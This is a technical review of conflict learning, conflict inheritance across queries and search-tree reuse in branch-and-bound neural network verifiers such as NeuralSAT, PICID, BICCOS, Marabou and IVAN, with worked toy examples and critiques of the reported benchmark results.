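Duong and colleagues present this as evidence for clause learning combined with restarts, but both versions learn clauses. To isolate the effect of learning, they would have needed a version that deletes its clauses when it restarts. They expect that changing the order of splits alone would help little, but they didn't test this. Some of the 20 additional proofs may therefore come from escaping a bad first split.

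Comparisons with other tools are also inconclusive. Across five benchmarks, NeuralSAT proved 411 properties, compared with 452 for α,β-CROWN and 367 for MN-BaB, neither of which learned clauses. On the small ACAS Xu networks, NeuralSAT proved 137 properties and the 2021 version of Marabou, which also had no clause learning, proved 138.

On the largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the learned clauses had 16 phases on average. Duong and colleagues point out that one such clause can block 2^62,448 assignments. But this is only one in 65,536 of all assignments, and the network can't produce most of them. DeepCDCL, which Zongxin Liu and colleagues presented in 2024, is another verifier based on CDCL.

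### Reading a conflict from a proof in PICID

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier of the same name that combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL. The verifier shortens conflicts using the proofs that Marabou can record for closed leaves.

The proof relies on a version of Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution, some weighted sum of the equations requires an expression to equal 0 while the bounds keep that expression below 0. The weights are the certificate, which a checker can confirm using only arithmetic.

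Take the leaf (¬r3, r1, ¬r2) of the example at ε = 0.9, and write f1, f2 and f3 for the outputs of the three neurons. The definition of y gives the equation

f1 + f2 + 0.5·f3 − y = 0

The input region gives f1 ≤ 1.8. The decisions ¬r2 and ¬r3 give f2 ≤ 0 and f3 ≤ 0, and a bad output needs y ≥ 2.5. The left-hand side is therefore at most

1.8 + 0 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.7

so it cannot equal 0. This proof never uses r1, because neuron 1's output is at most 1.8 in either phase. The verifier can drop r1 without another bounding call.

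PICID checks the source of each bound used in such a proof. A bound from the original query adds nothing to the conflict. If a bound comes from a decision, PICID adds the phase chosen in that decision. If PICID deduced the bound earlier in the search, it examines the proof of that deduction in the same way, considering only facts it learned before that bound. The resulting conflict contains every decision on which the proof depends, directly or indirectly.

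This still leaves ¬r3 in the example's conflict, although it is unnecessary. Without it, neuron 3's output can rise to 0.9, and the sum becomes

1.8 + 0 + 0.45 − 2.5 = −0.25

which is still below 0. The same substitution removes ¬r3 from the other two leaves. All three conflicts therefore shrink to the ones in the table above by arithmetic alone, and the search takes six bounding calls in total. PICID has a minimization step, but in the algorithm that Isac and colleagues give, this step applies only to deduced bounds. A decision with a nonzero weight goes straight into the conflict, so PICID would probably keep ¬r3.

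The method grew out of work on making proofs smaller. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) traces the same dependencies to delete deductions that a finished proof doesn't need. Its best algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and added 7% to 20% to verification time. Many of the facts that Marabou records are therefore irrelevant to its final proof, but the percentages measure proof size, not how much shorter the conflicts become.

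Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. Both ran without parallel workers. The time limit per query was 90 minutes on ACAS Xu and MNIST and 30 minutes on SafeNLP, a benchmark of language classifiers.

| Benchmark | Queries | Proved UNSAT, Marabou | Proved UNSAT, PICID | SAT, Marabou | SAT, PICID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 82 | 95 | 40 | 42 |
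| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 202 | 246 | 578 | 620 |
| MNIST | 540 | 165 | 209 | 36 | 25 |

On the UNSAT queries that all the Marabou and PICID versions solved, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast on average. On one of the 20 queries in a fourth benchmark, a numerical problem led PICID to report UNSAT even though Marabou had found a counterexample. In its proof, PICID marked the steps it couldn't justify, so a user who checked the proof would have been warned.

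Besides learning clauses, PICID uses CaDiCaL for the search and adds a splitting rule from SAT solving. Isac and colleagues don't test these changes separately. PICID remains much slower than tools with stronger bounding. In the same experiments, NeuralSAT solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries, but its checker confirmed only 58 of its 135 UNSAT proofs within the time and memory limits, compared with 94 of 95 for PICID.

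### Conflicts as cutting planes in BICCOS

A conflict clause affects the search only after the verifier has fixed the phases of some of its neurons. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* introduces BICCOS, a method for α,β-CROWN that adds conflicts to the relaxation, so they can tighten bounds before the verifier splits any of their neurons.

Let s_i be 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive. Suppose a conflict contains active phases for the neurons in a set P and inactive phases for those in a set N. If all these phases held, the sum of s_i over P plus the sum of (1 − s_i) over N would be |P| + |N|. Every other combination of phases gives at least 1 less. Subtracting |N| from both sides gives the cutting plane

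(sum of s_i over P) − (sum of s_i over N) ≤ |P| − 1

For {¬r1} this becomes s1 ≥ 1, and for {r1, r2} it becomes s1 + s2 ≤ 1.

The relaxation allows each s_i to take any value between 0 and 1, and it limits the neuron's output to at most u·s_i, where u is the upper bound on the neuron's input. In the example at ε = 0.9, u is 1.8 for neurons 1 and 2. The single cut s1 + s2 ≤ 1 therefore gives

f1 + f2 ≤ 1.8·(s1 + s2) ≤ 1.8

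Limiting neuron 3's contribution to at most 0.45 lowers the bound at the root from 3.15 to 2.25, which closes the query without any splits. The clause ¬r1 ∨ ¬r2 contains the same information but has no effect at the root, because neither neuron's phase is fixed there.

Shortening still matters because the full trail (¬r3, r1, r2) gives the constraint s1 + s2 − s3 ≤ 1, which is always true in the r3 half, where s3 is 1.

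Cuts also avoid the clause lookups that could leave a GPU idle. Bound propagation gives each cut a nonnegative multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for splits. BICCOS extends the calculation so all subproblems can share one set of cuts, even if they come from splitting different neurons.

#### How BICCOS shortens a conflict

BICCOS scores each phase on a closed leaf's trail by how much the bound improved when the verifier added that phase. It keeps every phase whose split constraint has a positive multiplier in the final bound. Among the others, it drops those with the lowest scores and bounds the subproblem again. If the subproblem still closes, the remaining phases become a cut. In the experiments, BICCOS tried this only once per leaf and only in the first 40 rounds of the search, dropping about half the phases each time.

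On the example, this rule would turn {¬r3, ¬r1} into {¬r1} with one extra call. It would do worse on {¬r3, r1, r2}. Adding r1 left the bound at 2.70, so r1 has a score of zero and BICCOS would drop it. But the bound for {¬r3, r2} is also 2.70, so the recheck fails. The score doesn't reflect that r1 and r2 tighten the bound only when both are present.

BICCOS also tries to find conflicts that are short to begin with. It explores the tree breadth-first, because leaves near the root have short trails. Before the main search, it can grow several shallow trees with different splits and share cuts among them. The effect is similar to that of NeuralSAT's restarts, since a conflict from one tree may prune another.

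#### Results and ablations

The baseline is β-CROWN, which is α,β-CROWN's ordinary search without cuts. On queries from the 2024 competition, BICCOS raised the number of properties proved from 119 to 125 for CIFAR-100 and from 135 to 140 for TinyImageNet. These networks have 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, and at that size the older approach of taking cuts from a mixed-integer programming solver doesn't help. On a smaller CIFAR network called CNN-B-Adv, BICCOS raised the share of images proved robust from 47.5% to 54.5%.

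In the ablation, learned and shortened cuts account for 4.5 of the seven percentage points gained, and the shallow trees for another 0.5. The other two come from an automatic setting that can also add cuts from a mixed-integer solver. The text of the paper reports 54.5% with the shallow trees, but its table gives 52.5%. Adding the shallow trees raised the share of properties proved on two of the table's ten benchmarks, lowered it on four and left it unchanged on the other four.

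Learned cuts therefore seem to account for most of the improvement on CNN-B-Adv. The paper doesn't compare shortened cuts with full trails in the same search, so its only evidence for shortening is the mathematical argument. The average number of subproblems fell from about 63,800 to 18,600 on one CIFAR network but rose from about 1,600 to 26,600 on another. Each version's average covers only the queries it solved, so some of that increase may come from harder queries that the baseline never finished.

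### Lemmas from lookahead

All of these methods learn only after the search closes a subproblem. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, look for conflicts before the search starts. Their method fixes each ambiguous neuron as active, then inactive, and computes quick bounds for each case. If a phase leaves no possible counterexample, the opposite phase becomes a lemma. If fixing a phase forces another neuron's phase, the method records an implication, which is a conflict with two phases.

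At ε = 0.9 in the example, two of the six trials, ¬r1 and ¬r2, each give a bound of 2.25, so no counterexample can satisfy either one. The verifier can then fix r1 and r2 and close the query with one more call, for a total of eight including the root. Strong branching would run the same six trials but use the results only to choose the next split.

During the search, CaDiCaL checks each node's phases against the collected lemmas, and the verifier skips the node if its phases contradict them. The lemmas can also shorten conflicts from PICID and BICCOS. For instance, if r1 implies r2, a conflict that contains both doesn't need r2. If the lemmas can't shorten a conflict, the method adds its phases one at a time, starting with those that tightened the bounds most in the trials, and stops as soon as quick bounds show that the phases added so far can't all hold together. When a conflict shrinks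 to a single phase, the opposite phase holds for the whole query, and the method may repeat the trials with this information.

Davis and Wu added the method to two baselines that already learn conflicts, Marabou with PICID and α,β-CROWN with BICCOS. Each cell gives the number of queries without the new lemmas, then with them.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Proved UNSAT | SAT | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
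| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 99 → 124 | 24 → 24 | 40 → 15 |
| MNIST | Marabou | 102 → 137 | 27 → 29 | 122 → 85 |
| SafeNLP | Marabou | 242 → 266 | 596 → 575 | 238 → 235 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | α,β-CROWN | 91 → 92 | 100 → 100 | 9 → 8 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | α,β-CROWN | 88 → 90 | 94 → 94 | 18 → 16 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | α,β-CROWN | 95 → 97 | 70 → 70 | 35 → 33 |
| TinyImageNet | α,β-CROWN | 131 → 135 | 43 → 43 | 26 → 22 |

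The gains in Marabou are large for UNSAT queries, but on SafeNLP it found 21 fewer counterexamples, which Davis and Wu attribute to chance changes in the search order. The trials took 19.2% of the total time on MNIST and at most 6% on any other benchmark.

The gains in α,β-CROWN are small enough that they may depend on the setup. The BICCOS paper appears to use the same queries, since the number of queries without a known counterexample is the same on all four benchmarks. It reports 98, 97, 109 and 140 proofs for BICCOS, more than Davis and Wu obtained even with their lemmas. Different GPUs and settings may explain this gap, but it is larger than the lemmas' improvement of one to four queries. On CNN-B-Adv, the lemmas reduced the average number of subproblems by 71% but the average time for UNSAT queries by only 10%, so the subproblems they removed probably took little time.

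Davis and Wu count how often each part of the method succeeds, but they don't switch the parts off one at a time. In Marabou, attempts to shorten PICID's conflicts succeeded 93% to 96% of the time. This fits the example, where the proof alone leaves an unnecessary phase in the conflict. The check against the lemmas closed only about 1% of the nodes it examined in Marabou and 2% to 7% in α,β-CROWN. The check can be worthwhile even at a low rate, because it takes far less computation than a bounding call and may remove a whole subtree.

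### What happens to learned conflicts after the query

A verifier that learns conflicts can pass them on to the next query in compact form. At ε = 1.1 in the example, it can't drop ¬r3 from any of the three conflicts in the ¬r3 half, because each shortened conflict would cover a real counterexample. But it can combine the three into {¬r3}, because one of them applies whatever the phases of neurons 1 and 2. This conflict also holds at every smaller radius, so the query at ε = 0.9 could use it to skip all five calls in that half.

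None of the four systems keeps its conflicts for later queries. NeuralSAT preserves clauses across restarts but builds a new set for each query. PICID starts a new SAT solver for each query, and when it divides a query among parallel workers, the workers don't share clauses. BICCOS begins every search without learned cuts. Davis and Wu build their lemmas again for each query and leave reusing them across queries for future work.

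Davis and Wu justify that plan by describing their lemmas as facts about the network and its input region, independent of the query that produced them. This is true of implications that follow from neuron bounds alone, but not of every lemma. In the example at ε = 0.9, lemma r1 depends on the threshold of 2.5. With a threshold of 2.0, r1 would exclude real counterexamples such as (0.85, −0.9, 0.9), where neuron 1 is inactive and y is 2.20.

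## Carrying conflicts from one query to the next

Clause-learning verifiers such as NeuralSAT and PICID delete their conflicts when a query ends. In March 2026, Elsaleh and colleagues presented the Incremental Conflict Analyzer, an addition to Marabou that keeps conflicts from one query to the next. It saves the trail of every closed leaf and checks later searches against the saved conflicts. It doesn't change how Marabou computes bounds or chooses splits, so in principle it could work with any branch-and-bound verifier.

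### Conflict pools and the inheritance set

The program that runs a series of queries gives each one an identifier. When the verifier closes a leaf, the analyzer stores the leaf's trail in the current query's pool of conflicts. When the program starts a new query, it passes an inheritance set, which lists the earlier queries whose pools the verifier may use. The analyzer turns the conflicts in those pools into clauses and loads them into the SAT solver CaDiCaL.

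The program follows the refinement rule and fills this set with earlier queries that have larger radii or cover enclosing regions. Elsaleh and colleagues prove once for each procedure that the new query refines every query in its set, so the verifier doesn't have to compare regions while it runs. The proofs no longer apply if a program lists the wrong queries.

The pools have to be separate because a radius search can both raise and lower ε. If the search on the example network has tried ε = 1.1 and ε = 0.9 and now tries 1.0, the program lists only the query at 1.1. With a single shared pool, the conflicts from both queries would make CaDiCaL reject the root, even though the input (1, 0, 1) gives a bad output.

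### Checking a node against the pool

At each node of the new search, the verifier goes through these steps:

1. Compute bounds. If they rule out every bad output, close the node and store its trail.
2. If the node stays open, give its fixed phases to CaDiCaL as assumptions.
3. If no assignment of phases satisfies both the assumptions and the clauses, close the node without splitting it.
4. If unit propagation forces the phases of other neurons, fix those phases.
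5. If the node is still open, choose an ambiguous neuron and split.

Because the fixed phases are only assumptions, the solver can keep its clauses throughout the search and reuse them at the next node.

To see why step 3 is sound, suppose CaDiCaL rejects a node, but some allowed input x at that node gives a bad output. Every neuron has a phase at x, so x defines a complete assignment that agrees with the node's trail. (If a neuron's input is exactly zero, take the phase on the trail, or either phase if the trail has none.) No such assignment satisfies all the clauses, so this one violates at least one, which means x has every phase in some conflict. But a conflict is a set of phases that no allowed input with a bad output can have together, so x can't exist.

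The proof for step 4 is almost the same. If the clauses force neuron 2 to be active and x has neuron 2 inactive, then x again has all the phases of some conflict. When one forced phase leads to another, the argument applies to each in turn.

Both proofs assume only that every clause is a valid conflict for the current query. An invalid conflict can make the verifier miss a counterexample but can't produce a false one, because the verifier still runs every candidate through the real network. Mistakes in the pools can therefore make UNSAT answers wrong, but SAT answers remain reliable.

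### Why closed leaves save work only in groups

An inherited conflict saves no work when the new search reaches the same leaf again. The verifier computes bounds first, and on a smaller region these are normally at least as tight as before, so they would close the leaf without CaDiCaL.

The saving comes from several conflicts that together rule out a node higher up, where the bounds are still too loose to do so. If the verifier closed every leaf below a node in the old tree, the conflicts of those leaves combine to rule out that node. The conflicts of two sibling leaves differ only in the last phase, which is active in one and inactive in the other. Combining them removes that phase and leaves their parent's trail as a conflict. In the ¬r3 half of the example, {¬r3, r1, r2} and {¬r3, r1, ¬r2} combine into {¬r3, r1}, which combines with {¬r3, ¬r1} into {¬r3}. The three closed leaves therefore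 rule out the whole half.

The same steps work for a subtree of any shape. If it has m leaves, m − 1 combinations are enough to rule out its root, so a short refutation always exists. The subtree has 2m − 1 nodes, and the new search bounds only the top one before CaDiCaL closes it, so inheritance saves up to 2m − 2 bounding calls. It saves fewer if the smaller region would have let the verifier close some branches higher up anyway, and none if bounding the top node is enough to close it.

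A SAT solver suits this job because it can combine conflicts. Comparing trails one at a time would find only nodes that a single conflict rules out. CaDiCaL can also make trial choices when unit propagation can derive nothing more, which may be necessary if the old subtree branches on both sides. These trials involve only phases and clauses, whereas splitting the node would require new bounding calls through the network.

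### Seven calls instead of eleven

The simple verifier from the earlier radius search, which splits neurons 3, 1 and 2 in that order, closes four leaves at ε = 1.1 before it finds a counterexample. They give four clauses:

- r3 ∨ r1
- r3 ∨ ¬r1 ∨ r2
- r3 ∨ ¬r1 ∨ ¬r2
- ¬r3 ∨ r1 ∨ r2

At ε = 0.9, the search with these clauses goes as follows:

| Call | Trail | Upper bound on y | CaDiCaL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
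| 1 | (root) | 3.15 | no contradiction | split on neuron 3 |
| 2 | ¬r3 | 2.70 | contradiction | closed |
| 3 | r3 | 3.15 | no contradiction | split on neuron 1 |
| 4 | r3, ¬r1 | 2.25 | not needed | closed |
| 5 | r3, r1 | 3.15 | no contradiction | split on neuron 2 |
| 6 | r3, r1, ¬r2 | 2.25 | not needed | closed |
| 7 | r3, r1, r2 | 2.25 | not needed | closed |

At call 2, the bound of 2.70 is too high to close the node. With r3 false, the first clause forces r1 to be true, the second then forces r2 to be true, and these values violate the third clause. The verifier therefore skips the four nodes below ¬r3 and finishes in 7 calls instead of 11.

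An implied phase also helps in the next query, at ε = 1.0. CaDiCaL closes ¬r3 as before. At (r3, ¬r1), the bound is exactly 2.50, so the node stays open, and the fourth clause forces r2. The verifier fixes neuron 2 as active without bounding the inactive case and finds the counterexample (1, −1, 1) on its next call. The query takes 5 calls in total, compared with 10 without the inherited conflicts.

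Inheriting conflicts reduces the total from 108 calls to 71 over the ten queries that locate the radius to within 0.001. A verifier that tested the relaxation's worst input at every node would have no conflicts to pass on in this series.

Davis and Wu use the opposite order for the lemmas they learn within a query. Their verifier calls CaDiCaL on entering a node and computes bounds only if CaDiCaL doesn't rule the node out. In the example at ε = 0.9, that order would also avoid call 2, for a total of 6. The advantage of Elsaleh and colleagues' order is that the SAT solver may start with more phases already settled by the bounds. A verifier could also call the SAT solver both before and after computing bounds.

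### Splitting order and unfinished searches

CaDiCaL can close a node exactly when every combination of phases consistent with the node's trail contains a stored conflict. The new search has to reach a node that the old closed leaves cover completely, but it can follow a different tree to get there.

In the example, the four conflicts cover five of the eight combinations: the four with neuron 3 inactive, and the one with only neuron 3 active. If the new search at ε = 0.9 splits neuron 1 first and then neuron 2, it never reaches an open node that these conflicts cover. Inheritance then saves nothing, but the search needs only 5 calls, two fewer than the search with inherited conflicts and the bad splitting order. A better splitting rule would avoid some of the work that inheritance saves, so a gain measured with one rule may shrink with a stronger one.

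The order of visits matters too, especially after a timeout. When a depth-first search stops at depth d, each side branch along the path from the root to the stopping point is either completely closed or not yet started. If the verifier makes the same splits on a refinement of the query, which covers a smaller region, it can return to the stopping point with at most two bounding calls per level, one for the node on the path and one for the closed branch beside it. At depth 20 this is about 40 calls, even if the earlier search took thousands to get there.

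A breadth-first search that times out leaves many open nodes on the same level, so it completes fewer large subtrees. Verifiers that bound large batches on a GPU may have a similar problem. Their closed leaves would be just as valid, but CaDiCaL probably could not use them to rule anything out until deeper in the new tree.

### Three experiments

Elsaleh and colleagues compared Marabou with and without inherited conflicts on the three kinds of query series described earlier. In the last column below, a "use" is a subproblem that CaDiCaL closed or a phase that it fixed.

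| Task | Test set | Without inheritance | With inheritance | Conflicts stored per task | Uses per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius search | 1,000 digit images | 315.6 s, 160 solved | 233.5 s, 185 solved | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Repeated division | 491 certificate queries | 84.1 s, 489 solved | 43.9 s, 491 solved | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Explanations | 70 traffic sign images | 848.52 features | 844.21 features | 92.14 | 2.30 |

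Times are averages per task. For explanations, the figures are the average number of features left in the explanation when time ran out, so lower is better.

#### Radius search

The first test used a fully connected network for the MNIST handwritten digits, taken from VNN-COMP 2021. Its file name indicates two layers of 256 neurons. For each image, the program searched for the robustness radius to within 0.001.

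Inheriting conflicts made the search about 1.35 times as fast and raised the number of solved images by 25, or 16%. Most images, but not all, took less time. The additional solved images are stronger evidence of a benefit than the average time, because they show that inheritance let some searches finish within the time limit.

Inheritance made a moderate difference, but even with it, Marabou failed to find the radius to the required precision for 815 of the 1,000 images. The unsolved images might benefit more, because their searches produce many closed leaves before timing out. However, their trees may be so large that the stored conflicts cover only a small part of them.

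#### Repeated division of the region

The second test used the queries from the spacecraft-docking loop, where the network represents a Lyapunov function, whose value must fall as the spacecraft moves toward its target. The spacecraft's state has only four dimensions, so splitting the input region in half is much more effective than it would be for an image.

Of the 680 queries, Marabou solved 189 in its first attempt of 5 seconds. Elsaleh and colleagues excluded these because a program that never divides the region has nothing to inherit. The remaining 491 queries took about 11.5 hours in total without inheritance and 6 hours with it, a speedup of 1.92. Counting the excluded queries at the full 5 seconds each in both totals would lower the speedup only to about 1.88.

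The two queries that only the version with inheritance solved don't explain much of the difference either. If the baseline's average includes them at the overall limit of 1,200 seconds, they account for about 5 of the 40 seconds saved per query.

The time limits may have increased the gain. If the first attempt times out, the program runs two more with a limit of 7.5 seconds each. If both of those fail, it runs four with a limit of 11.25 seconds. Saving a few bounding calls can therefore let a half finish just before its limit instead of just after, which can save far more time than the calls themselves take. A program that set its limits differently might gain less from the same conflicts.

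Elsaleh and colleagues conclude that inheritance helps more when the queries in a series have stronger refinement relations. The results only partly support this. The regions in a radius search are all nested, yet the gain was smaller than for repeated division, where a region inherits only from those that contain it. A better explanation may be that a program divides a region only after a timeout, so every new query starts with the conflicts of an unfinished search. In a radius search, many earlier queries use smaller radii, so their conflicts aren't valid for the new query. The two tasks also used different networks, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

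#### Explanations

The third test searched for small explanations of a convolutional network's decisions on German traffic signs. The features outside an explanation could take any value in their range, so the regions were much larger than in a typical robustness query. To be safe, the program treated a TIMEOUT like a SAT answer and kept testing smaller groups of features. The explanations are therefore still correct when the verifier is slow, but they may contain more features than necessary.

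The final explanations were only 0.5% smaller with inheritance, so the main benefit was faster progress during the search, which matters to a user who may stop early. If the 930 excluded images would have shown no difference, the average reduction over all 1,000 would be about 0.3 features.

Judging by the pseudocode for this task, simpler forms of reuse could also help. When a group of features fails, the program halves it and tests the first half. If that half passes, the program keeps its features free and tests the second half as well. This frees the whole group again, so the query is identical to the one that failed. If the earlier query ended in SAT, its counterexample answers the new one without a search. A baseline that stored its answers would avoid solving these queries twice, and inherited conflicts might have a smaller advantage over it.

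Repeating a query is more useful after a TIMEOUT, because inherited conflicts may let the verifier get further. If it starts from scratch with the same time limit, it will probably time out again.

The program may also miss some chances to reuse conflicts. If the first half of a group fails, the pseudocode later searches the second half without passing on any earlier queries. Every region it tests there lies inside the regions of the larger groups that failed, so it could safely reuse the conflicts from those groups. The implementation may do this even though the pseudocode doesn't show it.

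### What may account for the savings

Only a small share of the stored conflicts had a visible effect. The number of uses was 8% of the number of conflicts in the radius search, 22% in repeated division and 2.5% for explanations. One use may depend on many conflicts, and one conflict may contribute to many uses, so these percentages aren't success rates for individual conflicts. In the example, three conflicts produce one use that saves four calls.

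Dividing the time saved by the number of uses gives about 10 seconds per use in the radius search and 24 seconds in repeated division. The second figure is surprisingly high for queries whose first attempt lasts only 5 seconds, although the amplifying effect of the time limits could explain it. The number of uses is also slightly unclear, because the results table gives it per verification task while the text gives the same numbers per attempt, and one task may involve many attempts.

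Another possible explanation is Marabou's new push and pop commands, which avoid encoding the network again for each query. The appendix that describes them doesn't state whether the baseline used them too. If only the version with inheritance did, some of the time saved didn't come from reusing conflicts. The effect would probably be largest in repeated division, which runs many short attempts on the same network. Testing a version that keeps the encoding but discards the conflicts would show how much each part contributes.

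The extra images solved in the radius search don't remove this doubt, since faster startup could also bring some searches under the time limit. But the example and the subtree argument show that inherited conflicts can avoid bounding calls regardless of the encoding. It's unclear how much of the 26% and 47% reductions comes from these conflicts.

Each task also used only one network or one training process, and all three ran on Marabou. Results for *proof sharing*, a related kind of reuse, suggest caution about extending these findings to other settings. Proof sharing speeds up incomplete verifiers by storing sets of middle-layer values for which the property has already been proved. If a new query's values at that layer fall inside a stored set, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) examines this technique across network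 architectures, properties, datasets and training methods, and finds that the share of queries covered by stored sets varies widely. Conflicts work differently, but their usefulness may vary just as much, and three tasks are too few to show whether it does.

### Publication and later work

The paper has since passed peer review. Dutertre and Könighofer (2026), in *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design*, list it among the 70 papers accepted from 224 submissions, each of which received at least three reviews. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments, and nobody seems to have published a test of inherited conflicts in a GPU-based verifier.

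The closest later work comes partly from the same researchers. Davis and Wu cite the refinement result as a reason to carry their own lemmas across queries, but their experiments cover only single queries. Bosman and colleagues study series of queries, reusing data from inside a mixed-integer programming solver instead of conflicts.

### Shorter conflicts and better splits

Elsaleh and colleagues leave shortening conflicts to future work. Each conflict includes the full trail of splits, some of which may have nothing to do with the contradiction. If the new search splits on different neurons, it may need many extra splits before a long conflict has any effect.

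CaDiCaL could supply some shorter conflicts with almost no extra computation. When a SAT solver rejects a set of assumptions, it can report which ones it used to derive the contradiction. Davis and Wu use this information to shorten conflicts within a query. Suppose a node in a later search has 20 fixed phases and CaDiCaL needs only three of them to reach a contradiction. Those three phases form a shorter conflict, which the analyzer could store in the current query's pool.

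Such a conflict follows from clauses the solver already has, so it adds no information about the network, but it can strengthen unit propagation. With the four original clauses in the example, propagation derives nothing at the root. If the analyzer stores {¬r3} after CaDiCaL has rejected that node once, every later query that inherits this conflict can fix r3 at the root.

The other improvement that Elsaleh and colleagues suggest is to use conflicts to choose splits, for example by prioritizing neurons that often appear in them. This could lead to poor splits if the conflicts contain full trails. If the verifier splits only on neurons, the neuron it split at the root appears in every conflict from that tree, whether or not it was a good choice. In the example, neurons 1 and 3 appear in all four conflicts from ε = 1.1, and neuron 2 appears in three. A rule that counted appearances could therefore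 choose neuron 3 first again, which is the choice that made the original search so long. Counting appearances would make more sense after the analyzer had removed the unnecessary phases.

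## Reusing the search tree

Conflicts from an old search may no longer hold once the input region grows or the weights change, so a verifier can't reuse them without checking them again. But it can keep the old tree of splits and start the new search from the leaves instead of the root. In 2023, Ugare and colleagues used this idea in IVAN, a tool that re-verifies a network after an update such as quantization.

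### Why an old tree is safe to reuse

Unlike a conflict, a split stays valid for any network, because it only divides the problem into a neuron's two phases, which together cover every input. The verifier bounds each old leaf again for the new query and splits any leaf that stays open. A poor tree can therefore waste bounding calls without making the answer wrong.

The old tree's splits must refer to neurons that exist in the new network. Quantization and fine-tuning change weights but leave the neurons in place. If an update swapped two neurons in a layer along with their weights, the network would compute the same function and the old tree would still be safe to reuse, but its splits would fall on the wrong neurons and probably help little.

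The saved leaves must also cover every combination of phases. A leaf with k fixed phases covers 1/2^k of the combinations, and no two leaves overlap, so the fractions must add up to 1. In the 11-call tree for the example network, two leaves have two fixed phases and four have three, which gives 2/4 + 4/8 = 1. If the verifier lost one leaf, it could close all the others and report a false proof.

Trees that cut the input region are harder to reuse when the region grows. The verifier has to store the position of each cut, such as x1 = 0.45, because the boxes produced by the cuts don't contain the new inputs.

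### How many calls plain reuse can save

Each split replaces one leaf with two, so a tree with s splits has s + 1 leaves and 2s + 1 nodes. A search that takes n calls from an empty tree therefore ends with (n + 1)/2 leaves. If the new query needs the same tree, starting from the leaves reduces n calls to (n + 1)/2. In the example, 11 calls become 6. The reduction is always less than a factor of 2, but approaches it as the tree grows.

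Reusing the old tree saves the calls at its inner nodes, so the saving stays the same even if the new query needs more splits. Starting from the 11-node tree saves five calls, one for each inner node, whether the final tree has 11 nodes or 1,001.

The next table shows results from reusing the old ε = 0.9 tree at other radii. The verifier splits neurons 3, 1 and 2 in that order, visits the inactive child first and tests the relaxation's worst input after each call.

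| ε | Answer | Calls from an empty tree | Calls from the six old leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | UNSAT | 1 | 6 |
| 0.80 | UNSAT | 7 | 6 |
| 0.95 | UNSAT | 11 | 6 |
| 1.10 | SAT | 1 | 4 |

At ε = 0.95, the verifier must check each old conflict before using it, but reusing the old tree still saves five calls. At ε = 0.7, the old tree has more splits than necessary. The root's bound is 2.45, so one call proves the property, while starting at the old leaves takes six.

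A program that stored its answers wouldn't run the query at ε = 0.7, because the UNSAT answer at 0.9 already covers it. But an update to the network can lower the root's bound as much as reducing ε to 0.7 does. For example, multiplying all three output weights by 7/9 lowers the bound at ε = 0.9 to 2.45.

The verifier could guard against reusing a tree that is too fine by bounding the root first. That would take one call instead of six when the tree is far too fine, and seven instead of six when it is as fine as it needs to be. It wouldn't help at ε = 0.8, where only part of the tree is too fine. One call closes the whole ¬r3 half there, but the old tree has three leaves in that half.

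### How IVAN improves the old tree

IVAN doesn't have to accept the old tree as it is. It uses the bounds from the old search to judge which splits were worthwhile, then works through these steps:

1. Verify the original network and save the tree with the bound at every node.
2. Score each split by how much it improved the bounds.
3. Remove splits with low scores, which leaves a smaller tree.
4. Adjust the splitting rule so that it prefers neurons with high scores.
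5. Bound the leaves of the smaller tree on the updated network, and use the adjusted rule to split any that stay open.

Ugare and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs and four ReLU neurons. Verifying the original network takes nine calls, as does verifying the updated one from scratch, because both searches build the same tree. Starting from the old tree's five leaves takes five calls, and so does starting from an empty tree with a better splitting order. Removing a poor split at the root before reusing the tree reduces the total to three.

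#### Scoring the splits

A split's improvement is the amount by which it tightens the bound in the child where it helps less. A split that closes one child easily but leaves the other unchanged thus has an improvement of zero. IVAN averages the improvement over all the nodes where the old search split a given neuron, and calls the average S. If H is the splitting rule's usual score for the neuron at a node, the adjusted score is

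λ·H + (1 − λ)·(S − θ)

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight IVAN gives the usual rule. The threshold θ determines whether a neuron's record counts for or against it. In one test with a digit classifier, the best settings for the adjusted rule alone were λ = 0.25 and θ = 0.01. With θ = 0, the adjusted rule gave no speedup, so penalizing bad splits seems essential.

In the 11-call tree, the bounds give these improvements:

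| Node | Neuron split | Bound before | Bounds after (inactive, active) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (root) | 3 | 3.15 | 2.70, 3.15 | 0 |
| ¬r3 | 1 | 2.70 | 1.80, 2.70 | 0 |
| ¬r3, r1 | 2 | 2.70 | 1.80, 1.80 | 0.90 |
| r3 | 1 | 3.15 | 2.25, 3.15 | 0 |
| r3, r1 | 2 | 3.15 | 2.25, 2.25 | 0.90 |

A score of zero is right for neuron 3 but wrong for neuron 1. Splitting neurons 1 and 2 closes every case, but the score credits only the neuron that is split second. BICCOS has a similar weakness when it scores the phases in a conflict.

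#### Removing a poor split

When IVAN removes a split, it keeps the subtree under the child whose bound changed less, since that child is more like the undivided problem, and deletes the other subtree. This is safe because the result is still a tree of splits. If the new query needs a split that IVAN removed, the search can make it again.

Suppose an update raises neuron 3's output weight from 0.5 to 0.7, which leaves the property true at ε = 0.9. IVAN removes the root's split on neuron 3 and keeps the subtree below r3, whose bound didn't change. The new tree splits neuron 1 and then neuron 2, and has three leaves: ¬r1, (r1, ¬r2) and (r1, r2). Each has a bound of 2.43 on the updated network, so three calls prove the property. It would take six calls starting from the six original leaves and 11 starting from an empty tree.

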